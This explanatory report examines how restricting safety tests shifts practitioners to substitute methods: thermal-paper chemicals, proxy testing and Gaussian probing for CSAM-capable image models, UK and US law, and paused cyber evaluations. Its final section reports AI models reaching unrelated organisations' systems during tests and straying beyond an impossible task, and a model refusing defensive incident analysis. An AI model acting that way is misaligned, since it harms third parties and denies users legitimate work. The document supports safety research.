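# Substitution effects when safety testing practices are restricted

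## What a substitution effect is and how to detect one

Engineers, scientists and regulators test products to find out whether they are dangerous, but some tests are dangerous themselves. These tests can injure animals or patients, damage other people's computers, or create material that a law exists to suppress. Governments, companies and professions therefore forbid or limit some testing methods. These restrictions can be laws, contract terms, professional rules or voluntary pauses. People who relied on a restricted method still need to answer the same questions, so many of them switch to another method, called the substitute. The substitution effect is the change in practitioners' behavior that the restriction causes, excluding changes they would have made anyway.

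### What testing is for

In artificial intelligence, evaluation means measuring what a system can do and how it tends to behave, so that someone can decide whether and how to release it. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do. Verification is narrower and checks whether the system meets its specification.

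Red-teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm. Unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating red-teaming as part of a cycle of test, evaluation, verification and validation.

A red team's failure to find problems does not show that a model has few of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources, and that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. If a restriction takes away a red team's best method, the team will still deliver a report, quite possibly a more reassuring one because it found fewer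 problems.

### Forms of restriction, and four responses

A criminal statute exposes individual testers to prosecution, sometimes regardless of motive. Regulation usually applies to firms, through licences or market access. Contract terms, such as a software company's conditions of use, bind only the people who accept them, and the penalty may be no more than a closed account. Ethics boards, journals and employers enforce professional norms. A voluntary pause binds only the organisation that declares it, and that organisation can end it. The form of a restriction affects how testers can avoid it. For example, a laboratory may escape a national statute by moving to another country, but a contract can still apply there.

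Many restrictions include exceptions that allow some testing. A safe harbour protects good-faith testers from prosecution, lawsuits or loss of access if they meet stated conditions. An authorised-tester regime bans testing in general but lets named organisations test under set conditions.

Practitioners who lose a method can do four things. They can switch to a substitute, often a proxy test, which tests something lawful or safe in place of the thing they may not test. They can stop testing for the danger (abandonment). They can keep using the restricted method under another law, in another country or in secret (relocation). Or they can invent a better method.

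Supporters of a restriction tend to hope it will lead to new methods, and they have some reason to. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* describes regulation as the main driver of substitution in European and American experience with chemicals, and early signals from regulators as a spur to innovation. But a new method can't be assumed to be better until somebody has checked it. A validated alternative is a replacement shown, before the old method is withdrawn, to answer the same question well enough.

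A substitute can be worse in two ways that are easily confused. It can be cruder, meaning that it gives the tester less information, or less reliable information, about the danger. It can also be more harmful, meaning that testing with it does more damage to people, animals or systems. If a city forbids engineers to load-test old bridges with lorries, and they calculate the strength from the original drawings instead, the substitute is cruder because the drawings do not show rust, but it hurts nobody. If a hospital loses the use of its scanners and the surgeons go back to exploratory operations, the substitute is more harmful. The surgeons may learn just as much as before, but they do much more harm to the patient.

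### Regrettable substitution

In chemicals policy, replacing a restricted substance with one that is as harmful or worse is called regrettable substitution. *Rethinking Directed Technical Change* (Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to a 2015 chemistry article, but a 2013 Environmental Defense Fund post, *Making regrettable substitution a thing of the past* (Harvey), had already contrasted it with "informed substitution". Agencies now pursue informed substitution through alternatives assessment, a comparison of the candidate replacements. Food Packaging Forum's *Regrettable substitution & the precautionary principle* describes the usual mechanism, in which regulators assess chemicals one at a time and manufacturers replace the one found hazardous with a close relative that still lacks safety data.

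Bisphenol A (BPA) is the standard example. Till receipts are printed on thermal paper, which needs a chemical called a colour developer to activate the dye when the printer heats it. That chemical was mostly BPA, which disrupts hormones and may damage fertility. France proposed a restriction in 2014, mainly to protect cashiers. The European Commission adopted it in December 2016, and it took effect on 2 January 2020.

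The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) tracked what paper makers did in the meantime. Its report *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) puts the EU market in 2014 at 247 kilotonnes of paper with BPA and 64 kilotonnes with its relative bisphenol S (BPS). In 2019, the last year before the deadline, BPA paper fell by 101 kilotonnes and BPS paper rose by 83 kilotonnes to 187, making BPS the most common developer. Later samples from more countries also suggest a shift to BPS. Food Packaging Forum's *Alternatives have replaced BPA as color developer in food labels* describes an analysis of 247 thermal labels from 15 countries that found BPS in 48% and BPA in 2%.

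BPS proved to have the same type of hazard as BPA. Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies, 25 of them in vitro only, and found hormonal potency of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. ECHA's *Agreement of the Member State Committee on the identification of 4,4'-sulphonyldiphenol* (2022) officially recognises BPS as toxic for reproduction and as an endocrine disruptor, a substance that harms health by interfering with hormones. Regulators had already listed BPS for evaluation as a suspected endocrine disruptor in 2014, the year of the French proposal.

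It is less clear whether BPS is as bad as BPA. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* puts its average oestrogenic potency, judged by how strongly it binds to oestrogen receptors, at 0.32 times that of BPA. A recent review, *Replacement bisphenols, phthalates, and micro-/nanoplastic exposures in human reproductive endocrinology*, rejects both the assumption that all the substitutes are safer and the claim that every one is more hazardous. The case for calling the switch regrettable therefore rests on the two chemicals sharing a class of hazard, and nobody has shown that cashiers ended up worse off.

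### Adding up the net effect

Substituting one chemical for another in thermal paper mainly changes the harm, since the shop still gets a legible receipt. Restricting a safety test can also mean losing the findings the test would have produced.

Take all the former uses of a restricted method. A share $s$ switch to a substitute, a share $a$ stop, and a share $c$ continue elsewhere, so that $s + a + c = 1$. (A newly invented method counts as a switch.) Let $h$ be the direct harm that one use does, and let $v$ be the value of its findings, counted as the harm that they prevent. The subscript 0 marks the old method before the restriction, 1 marks the substitute, and $c$ marks the old method in its new location. Per former use, the change in direct harm is

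$$s\,h_1 + c\,h_c - h_0$$

and the loss of information is

$$v_0 - (s\,v_1 + c\,v_c).$$

The net change is the sum of the two. A positive result means that the restriction made matters worse.

In an invented example, 60% of a restricted method's former uses switch to a substitute, 30% stop and 10% continue elsewhere. The old method does 10 units of harm per use wherever it takes place, and its findings prevent 20. The substitute does 12 units of harm and prevents 10. Direct harm per former use falls by 10 − (0.6 × 12 + 0.1 × 10) = 1.8 units, so an official who counted only direct harm would call the restriction a success. But the harm prevented by the findings falls by 20 − (0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 20) = 12 units. Overall, harm rises by 12 − 1.8 = 10.2 units per former use.

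The table varies the substitute, and in its last row the share who stop. All of its numbers are invented as well.

| Case | Change in direct harm | Information lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original substitute ($h_1 = 12$, $v_1 = 10$) | −1.8 | 12 | +10.2 |
| As informative as the old method ($h_1 = 12$, $v_1 = 20$) | −1.8 | 6 | +4.2 |
| Gentler, but still crude ($h_1 = 5$, $v_1 = 10$) | −6 | 12 | +6 |
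| Gentler and as informative ($h_1 = 5$, $v_1 = 20$) | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| The same, with abandonment down to 10% ($s = 0.8$, $a = 0.1$) | −5 | 2 | −3 |

Either improvement alone reduces the net loss, but both together only bring the net effect to zero. The substitute then does half the harm of the old method and finds just as much, but the loss from the 30% who stopped testing cancels that gain. The restriction produces a net benefit only if some of them adopt the substitute or the substitute improves further.

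The original 10.2 is the sum of the losses from uses that stop and uses that switch. Each use of the old method did 10 units of harm and prevented 20, a net benefit of 10. Each use that stops loses that benefit, and 30% of uses stop, which accounts for 3 of the 10.2. Each use that switches goes from a net benefit of 10 to a net harm of 2, a drop of 12, so switching is worse than stopping in this example. Since 60% of uses switch, they account for the other 7.2. Relocated uses change nothing, because the example assumes that the method does and prevents as much harm abroad as at home.

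Much of the argument over any particular restriction is about whether $v_0$ exceeds $h_0$. People who call for a ban often believe that the old test did more harm than its findings prevented, in which case abandoning it is a gain. The formula also requires a common unit for damage to identifiable subjects now and harm that strangers escape later. Someone who thinks that the second can never justify the first will reject the sum, whatever the numbers. The formula also holds the amount of testing fixed, but a cheap substitute may lead people to test far more often, which multiplies both its harm and its findings.

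### Showing that the restriction was the cause

The calculation is only as reliable as the claim that the restriction caused the change in shares. Testers change methods for many other reasons, such as price, fashion or better software.

In another invented example, country A bans a test, and the share of its laboratories that use the substitute rises from 20% to 70%. In country B, which has no ban, the share rises from 20% to 50% over the same years. A simple before-and-after comparison for country A would put the ban's effect at 50 percentage points. Subtracting the 30-point rise in country B reduces the estimate to 20 points.

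Economists call this difference-in-differences. The method needs data from before and after the policy on two groups, only one of which comes under it. It also assumes "parallel trends", meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the policy (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, 2025). *Understanding Difference-in-differences methods to evaluate policy effects with staggered adoption* (2024) notes that this assumption is untestable, because nobody can observe country A without its ban. Researchers instead check whether the substitute was already growing faster in A before the ban. If it was, the assumption is doubtful. If it was not, that is only modest reassurance, because such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a divergence, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) cautions.

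Two further conditions matter a lot for restrictions on testing. First, if practitioners react to the announcement of a policy, its effect begins then, and Baker and colleagues would date the treatment from the announcement. A study that dates it from when the law enters into force would count some of the response as a prior trend. Second, the policy must not affect the comparison group. Relocation violates this condition. When laboratories move a banned test from country A to country B, its use falls in A and rises in B, so the difference between the two countries counts the same tests twice.

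By these standards, the bisphenol evidence is good but incomplete. The most reliable figures come from members of the European Thermal Paper Association, who hold about 65% of the market. According to ECHA, their BPS paper amounted to 12, 11 and 15 kilotonnes in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then 34, 52 and 131 kilotonnes in the three years after the Commission adopted the restriction. That timing is hard to explain without the restriction, although the small rise in 2016 came before adoption, when the proposal was already public. The figures for the whole market are less certain because ECHA had to assume which developer most of the imported paper contained. ECHA also had no unrestricted region for comparison.

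Switzerland is not a suitable comparison because it banned both BPA and BPS in thermal paper from 2020. *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* reports that BPA's share there fell from 82.2% in 2013–14 to 10.8% in 2021, while BPS's share rose from 3.1% to 19.1%. BPS's share rose despite the ban, perhaps because the same manufacturers supply the whole continent. The EU restriction very probably drove much of the EU's switch to BPS, but nobody has measured how much.

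Biggi and colleagues come closer to a real test with their study of the Stockholm Convention, which in 2004 banned or strictly limited twelve persistent organic pollutants, including DDT. They collected more than 90,000 patents filed from 1965 to 2014 that contain functional and structural relatives of the twelve. They used software to predict each compound's toxicity and labelled a patent "regrettable" if it contained a compound that was both persistent and highly toxic. They compared these patents with ones from unrelated fields of technology that had none of these properties. After 2004, regrettable patents rose by 2.74 relative to the comparison group, an increase of about 150% over the earlier yearly average of 1.83. The rise did not begin before 2004.

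This study has a comparison group, a long run of earlier data and a check on the prior trend, all of which the ECHA figures lack or only partly have. But it covers patents rather than products on sale, and the toxicity is predicted. The comparison group also leaves out the safer replacements for the banned pollutants, which were growing in number too. The study is therefore evidence that the treaty led to more regrettable inventions, but not that inventors came to prefer them to safe ones.

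Tests are harder to count than patents or tonnes of paper. Few organisations publish how many red-team exercises they run, and an exercise dropped on a lawyer's advice leaves no record, so abandonment is usually the hardest of the shares to observe. Where counts are missing, the best evidence is often a dated statement from practitioners that they changed their method because of a rule. Such a statement can establish that the effect occurred in one organisation, but not the size of $s$, $a$ or $c$ across a field.

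## Image models: testing without generating child abuse imagery

Developers normally test what an image generator can produce by prompting it and looking at the results. They cannot do this for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a successful test would create illegal images. They have to assess the risk from indirect evidence or not assess it at all.

Reports of AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of more than 440,000 for the first half of 2025 alone, but this covers AI-generated material related to child exploitation more broadly. These figures are for reports rather than victims, and better detection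 may explain part of the rise. Most of the material comes from open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer who releases such a model cannot recall it if it later fails a safety test.

### What the law forbids

According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, any attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, even if it fails or is made to test a model's safety.

Federal law does leave some wholly computer-made images legal on paper, but a tester could not safely rely on this gap. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) traces it to *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to such images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which prohibits obscene synthetic depictions. Whether an image is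 obscene depends on community standards, how offensive it is and whether it has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, and nobody can judge these things until the image exists. Possessing an image that is indistinguishable from one of a real child is also a federal offence.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photorealistic AI images of child abuse, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers cartoons and other non-realistic ones.

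Kale and colleagues summarise who may do what, mainly from an American perspective:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

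A hash is a digital fingerprint that lets a company recognise a known image without keeping a copy. Under one exception, a company is allowed in some cases to extract numerical summaries from CSAM that it finds on its own platform and use them to train a detector. Hotlines such as NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation are allowed to hold the material and help others build detectors, but not to test what a generator can produce. Only law enforcement is allowed to run that test, which excludes the organisations with the skill to do it. Kale and colleagues warn that police forces may lack the budget or the technical expertise.

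### Proxy tests and abandonment

Kale and colleagues report two responses among developers. Some substitute proxy tests, as described in 2024 guidance from the child-protection organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. Others avoid testing for CSAM entirely, for which Kale and colleagues cite Grossman and colleagues (2025). Kale and colleagues don't say how many developers respond in each way.

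Developers publish little about their testing. Kale and colleagues looked for model cards, in which developers describe a model and its tests, for 14 widely used image and video generators. Five generators had none. Among the other nine, only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported an evaluation aimed at CSAM. The card for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 dealt with explicit content in general, and the remaining six reported no evaluation on children, explicit content or CSAM. Developers may have run tests they did not report.

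It is harder to show that the law caused the behaviour. The PROTECT Act is much older than today's image generators, so there was no earlier period when developers freely tested them for CSAM, and the before-and-after comparison that worked for thermal paper is impossible. CSAM can still be compared with other dangers. Kale and colleagues note that writing malware and training models on it is legal, and that leading AI laboratories build such data for their defences. They cannot do the same with CSAM. This contrast is consistent with the law having an effect, but disgust, fear for the company's reputation and concern for staff would keep many developers from generating abuse images even if the law allowed it, and nobody has separated these causes.

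### Harmless stand-ins

The main proxy is to test separately whether a model can depict children in ordinary settings and whether it can depict adult nudity, both of which a developer can lawfully check. If the model can do both, the developer assumes that it could combine them, even if its training data contained no CSAM. Kale and colleagues call this concept fusion.

Anyone who accepts this inference has a reason to remove either pictures of children or adult sexual content from the training data. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of data sets that include adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) tested whether this works, using "child wearing glasses" as a stand-in for CSAM. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers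 perceive that person as a child, but pictures of children wearing glasses raise no ethical concern.

The team first tried more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in images. The best found 93.9% of the images of children in a hand-labelled sample, but it flagged 35% of the images without children. They then filtered two data sets, one with 2.3 million captioned images from the web and one with 34.3 million images containing faces. They estimated that about 9,800 images of children remained in the first and 519,000 in the second. They trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions, kept everything else the same, and paid online raters to judge whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses.

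To measure difficulty, let $r$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

Creţu and colleagues looked for the smallest number of attempts, $n$, that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. For the filtered models it was 12 on the smaller data set and 9 on the larger one, only a few more than for the unfiltered models. If $n$ is 12, each attempt succeeds about 23% of the time, since $1-0.77^{12}$ is about 0.96.

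The filter helped somewhat. Raters were much less confident that any one image showed a child with glasses, and when they did see one, they put the average age at about 15, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. But needing a dozen attempts will not stop a determined offender. For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers no protection, because people who can modify the model can put the missing concept back. This held even in an experiment that imitated a perfect filter.

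Filtering also had side effects. Models trained on the filtered face images became worse at depicting playgrounds, and their pictures of mothers looked older.

Kale and colleagues tested the inference with a stand-in that does not involve children. They trained small image models on photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, using 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 pictures of people with glasses who were not blonde. The training data contained no blonde people with glasses. When it included 750 pictures of people with glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images still showed blonde people with glasses. With 1,000 such pictures, the share rose to 1.5%, a disproportionate increase that suggests a threshold.

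In a second experiment, with black hair instead of blonde, the researchers steered the model towards the combination to measure what it could produce rather than what it tended to produce. With 64 pictures of glasses, the rate was about 9%, and with 250 it was 27%. The hair colours differ, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The gap still matters for testers, because a model that almost never combines two concepts without steering may do so readily when steered.

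Neither study can show how readily a commercial model would produce CSAM. Kale and colleagues used low-resolution faces and do not establish how the threshold changes in larger models. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their proxy, a child in glasses, and that their images show faces and clothed bodies. They cannot check whether the proxy behaves like CSAM, because doing so would be a crime. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, add that a model may represent CSAM differently from the proxy, and that offenders may customise models in ways the proxy does not capture.

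Tests that use stand-ins also don't measure the safeguards around a model. Many commercial services use classifiers to block harmful requests and images, but a request for a child wearing glasses contains nothing for them to block.

For these reasons, proxy tests can discredit a safeguard, as Creţu and colleagues did with filtering, but they cannot certify that one works. A developer whose model easily combines the harmless concepts has grounds to suspect that it can combine the harmful ones, but learns much less if the model fails to combine them. Proxy tests are cruder than the banned test, but far less harmful.

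### Screening add-ons without producing images

Researchers have found a way to detect image-model add-ons specialised for CSAM that may be better than the banned method. People customise open-weight image models with small add-on files called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which adjust some of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Many are harmless, but offenders also make and exchange LoRAs specialised for CSAM, some aimed at particular children. The platforms that host LoRAs need to catch these before distributing them.

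Generating abuse imagery would be a poor way to test image models even if it were legal. Testers would have to prompt each add-on and review the results, and the platform Civitai reports that hundreds of thousands of new add-ons were trained in a single month.

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a method called Gaussian probing. It applies to diffusion models, the common type of image generator, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. The screening works as follows:

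1. The screener attaches the add-on to its base model.
2. The screener feeds the model samples of random noise, called probes, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. No text prompt describes a picture.
3. While the model processes the noise, the screener records the activations, which are the numbers that its inner layers compute at each step. The screener never turns the result into an image.
4. The screener averages the activations over all steps and probes. This gives a list of numbers that acts as a signature of how the add-on changes the model's internal computation.
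5. A classifier, trained on the signatures of add-ons whose type is already known, assigns the new add-on to a category: safe, adult or CSAM.

In the simplest version, the signature of an add-on $\Delta$ is

$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j),$$

where $m$ is the number of probes, $T$ is the number of steps, and $H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$ stands for the activations at step $t$ when the model processes probe $\nu_j$. The method relies on the fact that training an add-on on one kind of image shifts the model's internal responses in a consistent way, even when nobody asks for that kind of image.

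Suriyakumar and colleagues developed the method using adult pornography as a proxy for CSAM. They trained 1,000 add-ons on pornography and 1,000 on ordinary pictures, and checked that they could tell the two groups apart by their signatures. They then tested the method on add-ons specialised for CSAM, which they could do only through organisations with legal authority to hold such material. Those organisations, which the paper does not name, kept all the CSAM and the add-ons specialised for it, and the researchers never possessed either.

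The classifier recognised every CSAM add-on tested for all three base models, but the samples were small, so it could still miss a fair number in practice. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses among $n$ add-ons is $(1-p)^n$. The last column of the table gives the $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%, on the generous assumption that the samples are representative.

| Base model | CSAM add-ons tested | Missed | Miss rate that the result cannot rule out |
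|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The classifier wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the safe add-ons as CSAM for the first two base models, and 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev, where computing and security constraints limited the team to 4 probes instead of 512. It also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of the adult add-ons as CSAM. Some of those labels may be correct, since the adult add-ons came from a public platform and nobody knows exactly what their makers trained them on.

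Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when a platform screens many add-ons. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 add-ons, 100 of which are specialised for CSAM, and the classifier catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the rest. It then raises 999 false alarms, and only about one flag in eleven is correct. The platform cannot lawfully check the flagged add-ons by generating images, so it has to remove add-ons on suspicion or find other evidence.

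The study also offers rare evidence of how well a proxy predicts the real task. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared their method, Gaussian probing, with a simpler classifier that examines an add-on's weights directly. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful add-on above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On ordinary and adult add-ons from Civitai, the simpler classifier scored 0.920 and Gaussian probing scored 0.924. On CSAM add-ons, the simpler classifier scored only 0.68 to 0.87, well below Gaussian probing. The team attributes its lower scores to the small number of examples, so the content itself may not be the reason. Still, the scores on the original Civitai add-ons would not have shown which method to choose. One hint came when the team disguised those add-ons without changing what they do. The simpler classifier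 fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing scored 0.943.

Gaussian probing tests only whether someone trained a particular add-on on CSAM. It does not cover merged models, or add-ons that are harmless alone but produce CSAM together. It also does not yet work on a general model without an add-on, so it cannot replace the test a developer would want before releasing a new model. Suriyakumar and colleagues present their results as evidence that the categories are separable, and do not claim near-perfect detection in deployment. Outsiders will struggle to repeat the study because the team withholds how it gained access to the add-ons, to avoid helping offenders find them.

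### The UK's testing defence

The United Kingdom has chosen an authorised-tester regime. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The term covers programs, electronic files and services made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. It does not cover general models that are merely capable of producing such images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers.

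That assurance does not let developers test, because generating the images was already a crime under the 1978 Act. Section 111 of the new Act therefore adds a "technology testing defence". According to Mai and colleagues, the government may authorise approved organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM. The defence also covers sexual images of adults made without their consent. According to the factsheet, the Secretary of State may permit "relevant organisations" to possess CSA image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as preventing crime by testing what a model can do.

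The factsheet names no organisations and lists no conditions. Much therefore depends on whether ministers use the power to admit AI companies or only child-protection bodies, how testers must store and destroy what they generate, and whom they must tell about a dangerous model. Mai and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, section 111 had commenced but was not yet operational, so testers could not yet use it. In August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked the image-generator offences as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

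The Act's other defences to the image-generator offence protect the intelligence services, the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company might argue that testing prevents crime, but it would have to prove this in court after being charged. Few company lawyers would approve a routine testing programme on that basis, which is why permission in advance matters.

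The testing defence permits testing but does not require it, so a developer who prefers not to look for the problem can decline to apply. Kale and colleagues, some of whom work at Thorn, want governments to make child-safety risk assessments compulsory before developers deploy AI systems. This would not require developers to run the direct test, since they could base the assessment on proxies, but it would address abandonment, which a permission alone does not.

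### The United States has no equivalent

Mai and colleagues find no exemption for testing in American federal or state law. Their overview treats the states as a group, so it could miss a narrow exemption in a single state. Such an exemption would be of limited use because federal prosecutors could still bring charges. The Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security researchers applies to computer-fraud law and does not cover CSAM.

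Recent state laws have mostly added prohibitions. Texas bans developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess, produce or distribute tools designed for that purpose. Like the British offence, these laws apply based on intent or design, so they do not cover general-purpose models. Neither law allows anyone to generate the images as a test.

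Kale and colleagues propose that policymakers create secure, narrowly scoped ways for vetted institutions to evaluate whether models can produce CSAM. This resembles the British regime more than a safe harbour. In the meantime, they advise developers to work with hotlines and law enforcement. According to their table, though, hotlines aren't allowed to generate CSAM either. Working with a hotline can help a developer build better detectors, but only the police could directly test whether a model can produce CSAM.

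### Reasons to keep the ban strict

Kale and colleagues describe the drawbacks of the restrictions at length but still call the restrictions "ethical and necessary". One reason is that if the law excused anyone who claimed to be testing a model, offenders would make that claim and prosecutors would have to disprove it. That could be hard, because an offender and a tester may own the same software and type similar requests. Naming the authorised testers in advance largely removes the excuse, but it also excludes independent researchers whom nobody has vetted.

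Another reason is the harm to the children depicted. Mai and colleagues argue that generating a new abuse image itself revictimises the child, which sets CSAM apart from most other misuse of AI. According to the UK government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models that imitate 128 different named victims of abuse. Someone testing a general model may also reproduce a real victim, even if the child looks fictional, because investigators have found CSAM in data sets used to train popular image generators.

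Testing also harms the testers. Kale and colleagues cite research on trauma among content moderators, police officers and people who label data. Automated testing would reduce the exposure, but they think image models still need human red-teamers, because unusual requests can defeat safeguards that pass automated tests. Every successful test also leaves a file that somebody must secure and destroy, and Kale and colleagues list leakage among the risks of any authorised scheme.

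In the earlier formula, then, the direct harm of the banned test, $h_0$, is substantial. Whether an exemption is worthwhile depends on how much the test would reveal that proxies do not. A developer whose model easily combines harmless concepts already has a reason to strengthen its safeguards, and generating abuse images to confirm that the model can produce them would add little. The direct test is more useful for checking whether the safeguards withstand real requests and whether the proxies predict the model's real behaviour at all.

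Mai and colleagues suggest that organisations authorised under section 111 repeat proxy studies on real data, to learn which proxies give valid conclusions and when they fail. If a few such bodies did this, everyone else could use the harmless proxies with more confidence, without generating CSAM themselves. These bodies would have to repeat the studies regularly, because offenders keep finding new ways around safeguards and a fixed set of tests soon goes out of date.

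## Cyber evaluations: from live internet access to sealed test environments

Criminal law keeps developers from testing image models for CSAM, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted its own cyber testing. On 23 July 2026 it stopped all of its cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In tests during 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the systems of real organisations that were not involved in the tests. Anthropic restarted its evaluations within weeks under stricter conditions, and the new tests may reveal less than the old ones.

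### What the tests measure

A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides secret information, the flag, on a networked machine and tells the model to break in and retrieve it, without prescribing a method. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began in February 2025 by running Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, and later added benchmarks that measure whether a model can find new vulnerabilities. The results help Anthropic design a model's safeguards and release it safely.

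These tests mainly measure a model's capability, but the transcripts also show how it tends to behave, such as whether it sticks to its assigned target.

Testers usually switch off some of the model's safeguards before a cyber evaluation. Anthropic's released models come with classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time and block requests such as those for malware. With the classifiers on, the test would mostly measure them, and Anthropic would not learn what an attacker could do after getting around them. Other kinds of testing need similar exceptions. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some external filters that would have interfered, according to Anthropic. The models in the July 2026 cases kept their safety training, so they were not versions built to comply with every request.

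Turning off a model's safeguards for a test also removes a layer of protection, so the test's safety depends on how well the tester has contained the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

Safeguards can also lead defenders to switch models. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to use Claude while responding to an intrusion by OpenAI's models. Claude refused because its guardrails did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one, so Hugging Face switched to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Alex Stamos, an executive at an AI security firm, blamed White House restrictions for making American models harder to use for defence. This is a documented substitution, but it happened in incident response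 rather than testing, and nobody has shown that the Chinese model did the job worse.

### How long the pause lasted

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It published its findings on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 runs. Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access, affecting three organisations.

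Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

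Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes different pauses for different activities. The table includes some training because Anthropic paused that too. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success.

| Activity | Stopped | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | 23 July | After a "brief" pause, by 31 August |
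| External cyber evaluations of pre-release models | 23 July | By 31 August, so after 39 days at most |
| Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | After the incidents | Mostly after several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August |

Anthropic gives no restart date for either kind of evaluation. Outside testers probably waited longer than Anthropic's own staff, since the company describes only the internal pause as brief.

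Although the pause was voluntary, it also stopped the work of outside testers. They can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, so they could not continue the same tests elsewhere and had to test other models or wait.

### The conditions for restarting

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally. By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access, and the only outside connection is to the model itself. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

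They should also let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real runs. The model analyses the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which runs without internet access and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, models often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to stray outside the exercise. In the January incident, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the task became impossible, and the model looked for other ways to complete it only after eight failed attempts to exit. An impossible task also spoils the measurement, because capable and weak models both fail it.

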